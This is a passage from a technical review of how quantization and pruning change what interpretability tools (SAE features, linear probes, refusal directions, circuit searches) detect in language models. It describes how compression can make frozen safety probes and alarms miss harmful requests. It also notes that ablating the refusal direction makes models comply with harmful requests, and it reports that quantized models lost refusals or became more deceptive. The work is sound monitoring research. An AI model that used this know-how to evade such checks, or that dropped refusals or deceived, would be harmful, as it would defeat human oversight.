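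All these methods leave the activations at 16 bits. Activation quantization also rounds the vectors that the model computes as it runs, usually with one step size per token, set by the largest value in the vector. At 4 bits, the vector (8, 0.5, −0.4, 0.3) has a step of 8/7, or about 1.14. Values within half a step of zero round to zero, which leaves (8, 0, 0, 0). The vector (8, −0.5, 0.4, −0.3) rounds to the same result, so even a refitted probe could not tell the two apart.

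Activation quantization usually rounds only the inputs to weight matrices and leaves the residual stream at higher precision. A probe on the residual stream may therefore detect information that the next layer never receives.

### Duan's test of SAE features

Duan tested whether a frozen SAE gives the same readings after plain weight rounding. The study used two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with published SAEs for the residual stream after one middle or late layer. Duan ran the original and rounded versions of each model on the same Wikipedia text, 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma, and passed both sets of activations through the same SAE, so only the model's weights differed.

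Duan calculated the Pearson correlation between each feature's activations in the two versions across all tokens. The analysis covers the 5,688 features in Pythia and 7,144 in Gemma that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model. A feature "survives" if its correlation exceeds 0.9.

| Bits | Pythia: perplexity change | Pythia: features surviving | Gemma: perplexity change | Gemma: features surviving |
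|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At moderate precision, most features that fail are degraded rather than lost. At 6 bits, 48.7% of Gemma's features had a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9, and none fell below 0.5. At 4 bits, however, 54.7% fell below 0.5.

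The 0.9 threshold has a simple interpretation if rounding adds independent noise to a feature. Let S be the standard deviation of the feature's original activations and N that of the noise. The correlation is then

c = 1 / √(1 + N²/S²)

This exceeds 0.9 when N is less than about 48% of S. The cutoff is still a choice. For Pythia at 6 bits, lowering it to 0.8 would raise survival from 62.4% to 80.1%, and raising it to 0.95 would reduce survival to 44.4%. Correlation also doesn't measure changes of scale. If a feature's activations all shrink by half, the correlation is still 1, but an alarm set to trigger at a fixed activation level might stop going off.

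The noise formula also suggests that features with weak signals should fail, and Duan's data fit this. In Gemma at 6 bits, 5% of features survived in the quarter with the lowest peak activations, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. For Pythia the figures were 13% and 96%. A simple classifier that used four statistics from the original model, including peak activation and how often the feature fires, predicted survival with an AUC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5.) An auditor could therefore estimate which features to distrust before anyone quantizes the model.

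Pruning damaged almost the same features as rounding. Duan deleted the smallest weights until perplexity was close to its value at 6 bits, which removed about 17% of the weights. The Jaccard overlap between the two sets of failed features (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma. Nearly every Gemma feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning. The overlap was still only 0.79 because pruning damaged more of Gemma's features than rounding did, and that difference limits the overlap to about this value. This fits the idea that a feature's vulnerability depends more on the strength of its signal than on the kind of disturbance.

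### How much the SAE result supports

Duan's most striking claim is that perplexity can improve while features fail, as it did for Gemma at 7 bits. But the original Gemma model's perplexity was strangely high in this study, at 459 when Duan split the text into separate blocks of 256 tokens and 46 with overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured 8.73 for the same model on the same collection of text, with a beginning-of-text token at the start of every window. Gemma models predict text poorly without this token, so its absence is one possible cause of Duan's high figures.

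Duan found the improvement at 7 bits in five separate samples of text, so it is unlikely to be luck. It could still result from running the model under conditions in which it works badly, and the survival rates might differ in a model working normally. On Pythia, perplexity never improved. At 7 bits it rose by 2.3% while 13.7% of features failed, and at 6 bits it rose by 14.7%, which a developer would probably notice. The Pythia results support the weaker claim that a small rise in perplexity can accompany substantial feature damage.

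The 4-bit results are weak evidence about quantization that preserves behaviour, because the models' behaviour got much worse. Developers also rarely deploy models with plain 4-bit rounding. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu used GPTQ and rotation on Gemma-2-2B, perplexity rose by 9%, from 8.73 to 9.53, even though they also quantized the activations to 4 bits. Duan's plain rounding of the weights alone raised it by 46%. Better methods might preserve more features too, but Duan did not test them.

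The choice of layer made a large difference. When Duan repeated the Pythia test at layer 2, 99.95% of features survived at 6 bits, compared with 62.4% at layer 4. Duan presents this as evidence that the pattern is not specific to one layer. Survival does fall with precision at both layers, but 6-bit quantization would barely affect an auditor reading layer 2. Errors that build up from layer to layer could explain the gap, although the two layers also have different SAEs.

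Duan did not refit an SAE on the rounded models, so its results cannot be used to distinguish misalignment from lost information. Aligning the two models' activations, as McCann did with a rotation, and then applying the old SAE would check this with less compute than refitting.

*Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, a LessWrong post, reports a more optimistic result. It applies frozen SAEs to Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, quantized to common 8-bit and 4-bit formats, and measures the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct. At 4 bits, this fraction rose only from 0.0035 to 0.0038 in the smaller model and from 0.0042 to 0.0044 in the larger one.

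This result is compatible with Duan's because an SAE can rebuild a slightly altered vector accurately by using slightly different feature strengths, and the test does not compare individual features. A few directions with very large values can also dominate the total variance, so weak features could change a lot without affecting the score much. The post acknowledges that good reconstruction is necessary for identifying features but does not prove that the features are the same.

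### When rounding deletes part of the signal

Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested whether quantization does more harm than random noise of the same size. In one experiment, they rounded the residual stream after a single block in models from four families, then tested the models on an induction task, which requires copying the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. The models kept 0.1% of their original accuracy with 3-bit rounding and 68% with Gaussian noise of the same size. They also kept about 70% when each rounding error had its original size but a random sign, so the damage came from the pattern of the errors rather than their size.

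The pattern arises because rounding sets the small values to zero together, as in the example of (8, 0.5, −0.4, 0.3), while random noise pushes some of them up and others down. Rounding accordingly tended to lower SAE feature activations, while noise of the same size tended to raise them. After this kind of rounding, a frozen alarm that goes off above a fixed threshold would therefore be prone to missed detections.

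The second part of the study used a setting closer to deployment, rounding the input to every weight matrix to 4 bits. Without rotation, rounding set 93–98% of the values entering the last matrix of each MLP to zero. These values accounted for 19–31% of the vector's energy (the sum of its squared values). After a full rotation, rounding set 19–22% of the values to zero, and they accounted for only 0.5% of the energy. The error then acted much more like noise. Gaussian noise of the same size caused 81–121% as much damage on the induction task as the rounding error did, depending on the model.

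An auditor can check in advance which case applies by dividing the largest value in an input vector by its root-mean-square. This ratio, the crest factor, averaged 7 to 47 for unrotated inputs and 3.5 to 3.9 after full rotation. Sathyanarayanan and Xu treat a high value as a warning but don't use it to predict how many benchmark points the model will lose.

Even with rotation, perplexity understated how much accuracy the models lost on factual questions. It still ranked settings well, and in 33 of 34 comparisons the setting that raised perplexity more also reduced accuracy more. But with well-chosen settings, perplexity rose by 6–16% while accuracy fell by 10–23%. Each model got 139–164 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before quantization, and only 44–58 right that it had previously got wrong. Unlike the flips that Dutta and colleagues counted on multiple-choice tests, which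 largely cancelled out, these changes left a clear net loss.

The quantized models were most likely to lose rare facts. They lost 43–51% of the facts that none of the other three models in the study knew, but only 6–9% of those that all three knew (19% for the smallest model). The gap remained among facts that the original model was equally confident about. Perplexity depends mostly on common patterns in text, so these losses have little effect on it. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Akcora and Leung, 2026) suggests a more direct measure, the overlap between the questions that the original and quantized models answer correctly.

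These tests measure what the model can still do, and an auditor's probe might do better or worse than the model. But if facts behave like SAE features, quantization is most likely to harm probes for things the model represents weakly.

### Weak signals and broken computation

Quantization can degrade a model gradually, but very coarse rounding can stop it from working at all. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared 4-bit and 2-bit GPTQ versions of Llama-3.1-8B on questions about simple facts.

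The logit lens multiplies a vector from a middle layer by the matrix that normally produces the next-token scores. This shows which answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. In the 4-bit model, the correct answer emerged in the middle and later layers even on questions the model went on to get wrong, though more weakly than in the original model. It typically ended up among the top five candidates. In the 2-bit model, the correct answer did not emerge at any layer, and its final rank was in the thousands.

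Zhou and colleagues then inserted activations from the original model into the quantized ones. In the 4-bit model, replacing the vector at the last token of the question's subject in an early layer often restored the right answer. In the 2-bit model it did not help, because the later layers could not use even a correct input. The 4-bit result is encouraging for frozen tools, because the later layers could not use the original's activations unless the two models still represented the fact in much the same way.

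Other measurements gave similar results. At 4 bits, the 50 main directions of variation in the activations remained over 80% similar to the original model's, though individual weak features could still fail. At 2 bits, the similarity was near zero, over 30% of the inputs to the MLP's gates changed sign, and the most active neurons were mostly different ones. However, the 2-bit model got almost every question wrong, so its results don't show what happens when quantization preserves behaviour.

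*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) found that quantization barely changed the number of "dead" neurons, whose activations stay close to zero on every input in a dataset. In the first layer of Microsoft's Phi-2, 21.51% of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 21.46% at 4 bits. The Llama, Qwen and Mistral models had almost no dead neurons at any precision, so the test had little chance of finding a difference. Similar totals also don't show that the same neurons are dead at each precision. The number of neurons with a strong influence on the answer changed more, from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 and from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. The study covers only three layers of each model and does not examine whether neurons still represent the same things after quantization.

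Low precision can also make an interpretability method less accurate. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to speed up an automatic search for circuits in GPT-2 by rounding all weights and activations to an 8-bit floating-point format. The search swaps one component's activation at a time and looks for a change in the output. In this format, the numbers between 16 and 32 are 2 apart, so 16 + 0.5 is rounded to 16. Rounding erased such small effects, and the search became much less accurate. Keeping the attention head under study at 32 bits largely fixed the problem, even with the other heads at 8 bits. An auditor who runs such a search on a quantized model may therefore miss a circuit that is still there.

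### The refusal direction stays, but refusals can disappear

Many chat models refuse harmful requests with the help of a single direction in the residual stream. To find it, researchers average the activations for harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

r = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests)

Removing this direction from the activations makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

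Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, recalculated the refusal direction in compressed versions of two Llama chat models rather than reusing the original. After 8-bit quantization or AWQ, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to 0.996 with the original (an angle of 5 to 8 degrees), and the best direction came from the same layer and token position. Pruning changed the direction much more. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because they keep the original refusal mechanism. However, their table of attack success rates omits the quantized models, and they rely on earlier benchmarks for the claim that quantization is safer.

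Kadadekar's audit also examined the internals of 17 of the 51 versions, all full-precision, AWQ or GPTQ. The refusal direction kept a cosine above 0.97 in every quantized model, including those whose refusal rates had fallen by more than 50 percentage points, so checking the direction alone is not enough to tell whether a model still refuses reliably.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so the refusal direction can stay the same even when refusals disappear. Suppose harmful requests average 10 along this direction and harmless ones average 0, and later layers refuse when the value exceeds 5. If quantization reduces the harmful average to 4, the direction calculated from the averages is unchanged, but the model now usually complies with harmful requests. Rounding could also damage the later layers that turn this signal into a refusal. Kadadekar did not test these explanations and lists the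 direction's magnitude as future work.

The other three internal measures did no better at separating dangerous models from the rest:

- The change in the model's uncertainty about its first token did not differ detectably between dangerous and other models.
- Neither did changes in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.
- Neurons that responded very differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but this was true across the quantized models in general.

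Seventeen models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, especially as seven of the eleven quantized ones were dangerous, leaving few safe ones for comparison. The measures were also general diagnostics, not classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests.

A behavioural check worked better. Kadadekar measured how much the wording of refusals had changed, for example whether they still opened with the same stock phrases. The score flagged all ten models in which refusals had fallen sharply while quality held up or nearly held up, and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized versions. Kadadekar chose the features and cutoffs using the same models, so the score may be less accurate on others.

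### Probes for truth, harm and deception

A probe fitted on a quantized model can work well. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) fitted linear probes to three 4-bit models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes distinguished true answers from false ones with AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00 across four datasets.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the probes work. Each dataset had at most 400 items, with a fifth used for testing, and Aiersilan reported the layer with the best test score. The answers also came from the datasets rather than the models, so the probes did not have to detect a model's own mistakes. Most importantly, the results show that 4-bit models still contain a readable signal about truth, but Aiersilan did not fit the same probes at full precision, so we can't tell whether quantization weakened that signal.

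An auditor would want both frozen and refitted results, along with the original model's results for comparison. The main studies of language models each report only some of these.

| Study | Tool | Frozen tool tested | Refitted tool tested | Compared with full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | SAE features | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* | SAE reconstruction | Yes | No | Yes |
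| Chhabra and Khalili | Refusal direction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kadadekar | Refusal direction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aiersilan | Truth probe | No | Yes | No |

Few published studies test frozen harm probes across precisions. *NeuroFilter*'s probes for privacy attacks held up across levels of quantization, but they cover a narrow kind of harm. There seems to be no such test for deception probes. One would be useful because quantization can change how deceptive a model is. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding significantly raised a model's rate of deception on a benchmark, although the model could still follow instructions. The paper measured behaviour, so its results do not show whether a deception probe would have detected the increase.

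Indirect evidence suggests that many frozen probes would still rank inputs correctly after quantization. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests on base models and applied them unchanged to versions with further training. Their AUC stayed about the same even where the underlying direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. The refusal direction rotated by less than 15 degrees in the quantized models above.

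But a probe with a good AUC can still fail as an alarm, because AUC measures only whether harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, and an alarm also needs a threshold. In the example where the average score for harmful requests fell from 10 to 4, a frozen probe could still rank requests well, but an alarm set at 5 would miss most harmful ones. Even without quantization, the base-model probes needed a new threshold for each dataset, and on one set of prompts they flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that only sounded harmful. Resetting the threshold on the quantized model requires a modest number of labelled examples but no retraining of the probe.

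### Same predictions, different explanations

Some tools explain a single prediction by marking the parts of the input that mattered. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compared such explanations before and after weight quantization in five image classifiers. The classifiers had to tell pizza from steak or bicycles from motorbikes.

Rabbi and colleagues ran two methods, Grad-CAM and LIME, from scratch on each quantized model. Grad-CAM draws a heat map from the activations and gradients in the network's last convolutional layer. LIME makes many altered copies of an image, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model to estimate how much each region contributed to the prediction. The table gives the average correlation between the heat maps from the original and quantized models.

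| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

EfficientNet-B0 stayed competitive in accuracy at 8 bits, but its LIME explanations had little in common with those of the original model. LIME alters images at random, so its results can vary, but the near-perfect agreement for DenseNet161 suggests that this randomness is not the main reason for the difference.

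LIME uses only a model's outputs, so two models that gave equal outputs for every image would get the same explanations from the same alterations. The change in LIME's explanations therefore means that the quantized EfficientNet-B0 responds differently to altered images, even though its accuracy on the unaltered test images held up. This is a simpler interpretation than that of Rabbi and colleagues, who attribute the change to a difference in the models' internal reasoning. Grad-CAM does use the network's internals, and its explanations for this network changed less than LIME's did.

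The evidence is mixed on how quantization affects the written explanations that language models give for their own answers. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), researchers asked Qwen and Llama models which parts of the input had mattered to an answer. On average, these explanations became less faithful after quantization, especially in smaller models, and no quantization method was consistently best. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) reports that the effect depends on the method and the model, and that a quantized model sometimes explains itself better than the full-precision original.

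## Pruning and the survival of features and circuits

Pruning and rounding both change a layer's weight matrix W by some ΔW, which changes the layer's output for an input x by ΔW x. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a quantization step, but pruning changes each weight it removes by its full value, so the damage depends heavily on which weights it removes.

### What each pruning method minimizes

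By deleting the smallest weights, magnitude pruning minimizes the sum of their squares. It takes no account of the inputs that those weights multiply.

Wanda, a widely used alternative, first runs sample text through the model to measure the typical size of each input xⱼ. It scores the weight wᵢⱼ, which connects input j to output i, by |wᵢⱼ| times that size, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights in each row. This minimizes the sum of wᵢⱼ² E[xⱼ²] over the deleted weights.

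SparseGPT tries to minimize the average squared change in the layer's whole output and, like GPTQ, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, call this average squared change the perturbation energy, ε². It depends on the inputs only through the matrix Σ = E[x xᵀ]:

ε² = E‖ΔW x‖² = E[xᵀ ΔWᵀ ΔW x] = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

The last step works because xᵀMx is a sum of terms Mⱼₖxⱼxₖ, so its average depends on the inputs only through the averages E[xⱼxₖ], which are the entries of Σ. The diagonal entries are the inputs' second moments (their average squares), and the other entries measure how much two inputs vary together. Magnitude pruning in effect replaces Σ with the identity matrix, Wanda keeps only the diagonal, and SparseGPT uses the full matrix.

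Suppose a layer has one output and two uncorrelated inputs, with weights 1 and 0.5 and input second moments 0.01 and 4, respectively. Deleting a weight w then produces a mean squared change in the output of w² times the second moment of its input.

- Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight, 0.5, and causes an energy of 0.25 × 4 = 1.0.
- Wanda's scores are 1 × √0.01 = 0.1 and 0.5 × √4 = 1, so it deletes the weight 1 and causes an energy of 1 × 0.01 = 0.01.

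SparseGPT has a further advantage over Wanda when inputs are correlated. Suppose two inputs are always equal, with a second moment of 1, and have weights 0.5 and 0.4. Wanda deletes the 0.4 weight, which causes a mean squared output error of 0.16. SparseGPT can delete the same weight and raise the other to 0.9, which leaves the output unchanged.

### From energy to dictionary error

Let f(h) be an SAE's reconstruction of an activation h, and suppose pruning turns h into h + δ. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili assume that the SAE is Lipschitz, which means that moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most L times that distance. The reconstruction error can then grow for two reasons. The target has moved by ‖δ‖, and the SAE's output may have moved by up to L‖δ‖:

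‖(h + δ) − f(h + δ)‖ ≤ ‖h − f(h)‖ + (1 + L)‖δ‖

Write E₀ for the SAE's mean squared error on the original model. Squaring both sides, averaging, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the cross term gives

mean squared error after pruning ≤ (√E₀ + (1 + L)ε)²

For a frozen SAE, the pruning method changes ε but not E₀ or L. This suggests that magnitude pruning should harm the SAE most and SparseGPT least.

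### Frozen dictionaries on pruned models

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili tested this on Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, using frozen, published SAEs. They mainly deleted 50% of the weights, with further tests at 25% and 40%. Their measures come from four groups in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests:

- **Core** measures cover how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations, and how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.
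- **Absorption** occurs when a general feature, such as "starts with S", stays off for some words because more specific features cover them.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** takes a classifier that has learned a shortcut, such as guessing profession from gender, and tests whether deleting the SAE's gender features removes the shortcut.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** tests whether deleting one topic's features harms the classifier for that topic and spares the others.

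The table gives the averages for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B at 50% sparsity. Higher is better except for absorption.

| Measure | Original | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.876 | 0.778 | 0.851 | 0.828 |
| Match to the model's predictions (KL score) | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Absorption | 0.067 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.073 |
| SCR | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
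| TPP | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning did much more harm than the other methods, and the core scores understated the harm. The KL score fell by under 3%, while SCR fell by 57% and TPP by 79%. Wanda did not lower the KL score at all, but it still lowered SCR by 21% and TPP by 28%. An auditor could keep using the old SAE to reconstruct activations, but deleting its features to switch off a concept would have weaker and less selective effects.

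The paper's tables contain exceptions to its claim that the methods rank in the same order on every metric and layer of this model. In layer 22, for example, SCR was higher after magnitude pruning (0.442) than after Wanda (0.385) or before pruning (0.404). The three larger models all kept high core scores, but Pythia-70M's KL score fell from 0.926 to 0.642 under magnitude pruning.

On average across all pruning methods and metrics, the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B were the most sensitive at every sparsity level, but some individual metrics fell more in other layers. Under magnitude pruning, explained variance fell by 11% in the middle layers and 13% in the late ones. Under Wanda, TPP fell slightly more in the early layers than in the middle ones.

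As a remedy, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili pruned the early layers less. Sparsity rose from 20% in the first layer to 60% at the start of the middle layers and stayed there. At roughly the same average sparsity, Gemma's perplexity fell from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT, so the schedule helps the model predict text. They did not report SAE scores for it, so it is unknown whether the schedule also protects features, particularly as it prunes the sensitive middle layers harder than before.

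### How well the theory explains the results

The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a method with lower energy can still have a higher SAE error. The limit also seems very loose. It can never be lower than ε² itself, which averaged 31.9 in the early layers of the Wanda-pruned Gemma-2-2B, while the SAE's mean squared error there was 0.46. (This comparison assumes that both figures use the same units, as the paper's definitions imply.)

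Perturbation energy distinguishes magnitude pruning from the other methods, which caused about half as much of it. But it misranks Wanda and SparseGPT by SAE error. SparseGPT had lower perturbation energy than Wanda in the early, middle and late layers, but higher SAE error in all three. Its SAE error averaged 6.47, compared with 5.47 for Wanda and 5.26 before pruning.

The derivation also considers only a single layer whose inputs have not changed, but in a fully pruned model, pruning earlier layers changes the inputs to later ones. The middle layers had the lowest energy under every method, so their own pruning does not explain why they did worst. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili suggest that damage from early layers builds up there. But late layers receive damage from even more layers and did better on average, which the researchers acknowledge their theory does not explain.

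The Lipschitz assumption is a more serious problem. It holds for SAEs that use ReLU, but the Gemma dictionaries use JumpReLU, as Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) state in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. JumpReLU returns z if z exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. With θ = 1, it turns 0.99 into 0 and leaves 1.01 unchanged, so a change of 0.02 in the input changes the output by 1.01. The ratio of output change to input change grows without limit as the two inputs approach the threshold from opposite sides, so JumpReLU has no finite Lipschitz constant L. The theorem therefore does not cover the two Gemma models, including the one with the most detailed experiments.

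A corrected version is possible, because JumpReLU is the sum of a function that is Lipschitz and a jump:

JumpReLU(z) = ReLU(z − θ) + θ × (1 if z > θ, otherwise 0)

The corrected bound must include an extra term for each feature that crosses its threshold, equal to θ times the length of that feature's dictionary entry. Two pruned models with the same energy could therefore differ in SAE damage, depending on how many features were close to their thresholds. The experimental results do not depend on the theorem, and they still favour Wanda and SparseGPT over magnitude pruning.

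### Does a pruned model need a new dictionary?

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) compared frozen and refitted SAEs, which few studies of quantization have done. They pruned half of Gemma-2-2B's weights with Wanda, then tested the unchanged original SAE at layer 12, copies of it with 25% or 50% of their weights deleted, and an SAE trained from scratch on the pruned model.

| SAE used on the pruned model | Residual stream: explained variance | Residual stream: KL score | Attention output: explained variance | Attention output: KL score |
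|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.867 | 0.989 | 0.802 | 0.852 |
| Original, 25% pruned | 0.867 | 0.989 | 0.793 | 0.821 |
| Original, 50% pruned | 0.828 | 0.981 | 0.727 | 0.775 |
| Newly trained | 0.883 | 0.978 | 0.859 | 0.824 |

The paper concludes that pruning the original SAE works about as well as training a new one and saves a lot of computation. The table supports this for 25% pruning, but it also shows that using the original SAE unchanged works at least as well. Pruning the SAE makes it smaller but doesn't visibly adapt it to the pruned model.

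The new SAE reconstructed activations best but preserved the model's predictions slightly less well than the original. On the MLP's output, it scored 0.19 at changing a city's country without changing other facts about the city, while the SAE pruned by 25% scored 0.47. Differences in training could explain this, so these scores do not measure how much information the pruned model retains.

### Which features survive

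Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained separate SAEs on the original and pruned versions of Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They counted a feature as surviving if its dictionary entry and one from the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning. The largest gap was in Gemma 2 at 30% sparsity, where 79.4% of features survived under Wanda and 21.3% under magnitude pruning, a ratio of 3.7. The ratio was 1.3 in Gemma 3 at the same sparsity and 1.4 in Llama at 50%.

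Rarely active features survived better than frequently active ones. After 30% magnitude pruning of Gemma 3, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. The rank correlation between frequency and survival was −1.0 in 11 of 17 conditions. Each correlation rests on only five frequency groups, so −1.0 means that survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. The two-sided p-value for such a strict ordering of five groups is 2/120, or 0.017. The repetition of this pattern across models and methods is stronger evidence than any single correlation.

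The way the SAEs were initialized could also explain this pattern. The comparisons between original and pruned models used the same random seed for both SAEs, so both dictionaries started from the same random vectors. A rarely active feature gets few training updates, and may match its counterpart partly because neither has moved far from the shared starting point. SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 1.1–3.9% of their features by this measure, and Borobia and colleagues argue that survival rates far above this baseline must reflect the models. But the baseline comes from SAEs with different starting points, so it does not rule out this explanation. Repeating the comparison between original and pruned models with different seeds would show whether the shared starting point is responsible.

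Pruning also badly damaged many of these models. Removing 50% of Gemma 3's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity from 64 to 34,020, yet Google's published SAE left only 2.4% of the variance in the pruned model's activations unexplained, compared with 1.1% in the original. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even when the model no longer works. Pruning came closest to preserving behaviour when Wanda removed 30% of Llama's weights, which raised perplexity from 17.7 to 20.9. In that model, 95.7% of the rarest features and 56.5% of the most frequent ones survived.

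Borobia and colleagues then tested whether surviving features have a larger effect on the model's output. They switched off each of the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The average change differed by at most 1.2% between the two groups, so they conclude that geometric survival does not predict causal importance.

This test may have had little chance of finding a difference. To switch a feature off, the researchers replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature. In the original Gemma 3, that reconstruction left 37% of the variance unexplained. The SAE also used only 64 of its 9,216 features for each token, so most features were already off for most tokens. If the researchers compared the results with the unmodified model, as the description suggests, reconstruction error would dominate both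 averages and make them nearly equal. An auditor still has no grounds for treating a well-matched feature as an important one, but this experiment does not establish that match quality and importance are unrelated.

### Circuits in pruned and quantized models

A feature can keep its meaning while the components that compute it change, so circuits need to be tested separately. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared 50% Wanda pruning with 4-bit quantization in BLIP-VQA and LLaVA-1.5-7B, two models that answer questions about images. They compressed the part that processes the image and the part that passes the result to the language model.

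To find the circuits, the researchers ran each model on an image and on an altered version, for example with an object in another colour. While the model processed the altered image, they restored one component's original activation at a time to see how much of the original answer came back. They then compared the 25 most important and 25 least important components before and after compression.

| Model and method | Overlap of top 25 | Rank correlation in top 25 | Overlap of bottom 25 |
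|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-VQA, 4-bit | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| BLIP-VQA, Wanda | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| LLaVA, 4-bit | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| LLaVA, Wanda | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Elluru and colleagues conclude that pruning kept the circuits largely intact while quantization changed them. Their figures support the narrower claim that pruning better preserved the order of importance and the list of least important components. About 21 or 22 of the top 25 components stayed the same (an overlap of 0.72 to 0.80), and quantization did slightly better on this measure. The least important components can easily change places after a small disturbance, so the difference among them is weak evidence of whether a circuit diagram still shows the right components.

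To compare features, they used a crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once that gives each feature one direction in the original model and another in the compressed one. In BLIP-VQA, the pruned and original models shared 98% of features, but the average cosine between a feature's two directions was only 0.10. The quantized and original models shared 64%, with an average cosine of 0.69. LLaVA showed the same pattern less strongly. Many shared features were also weaker after pruning. If this is right, a frozen probe would often fail on a pruned model even where a refitted probe could find the feature.

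Such large rotations are hard to reconcile with the Gemma results, where a frozen SAE still explained most of the variance after the same kind of pruning. The models differ, and the evidence for the rotations is also weaker. Elluru and colleagues trained their crosscoders on 70% of a set of only 672 samples, and many features never became active. With the smaller dictionary for BLIP-VQA, 75% of features were dead in the pruning crosscoder and 24% in the quantization crosscoder. A dead feature's two directions get little useful training and could be almost unrelated. If the averages include dead features, they overstate how much pruning rotates features.

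On TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, quantization lowered BLIP-VQA's accuracy from 28.5% to 26.7%, while pruning lowered it to 22.7%. Some of the apparent difference between the methods may therefore reflect how much they damaged the model rather than the way they damaged it.

Elluru and colleagues also tested safety behaviour by giving a larger LLaVA model 420 harmful inputs. Its rate of coherent refusals fell from 39.0% to 33.9% with 4-bit quantization and to 22.0% with 50% pruning. The pruned model also gave incoherent answers 22.0% of the time, so its rate of harmful compliance fell from 61.0% to 56.1%, and a test that counted only compliance would have rated it safer than the original.

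### Do results from small models extend to larger ones?

Most of these experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili found that features survived slightly better in Gemma-2-9B than in Gemma-2-2B. Magnitude pruning reduced SCR by 29% in the larger model and 36% in the smaller one. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) instead examined how well the rest of a model compensates once a circuit is damaged.

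They used a task in which Mary and John go to a shop, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to continue with "Mary". Certain attention heads, called retrieval heads, find the right name and raise its score relative to the wrong one. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues split the effect of damaging these heads into parts that add up exactly:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the contribution the damaged heads lose, and H is the loss that reaches the output. R comes from other heads that normally suppress the predicted name and suppress it less when its signal weakens. B is the net change in the contributions of all remaining heads and MLPs, and N corrects for the final normalization.

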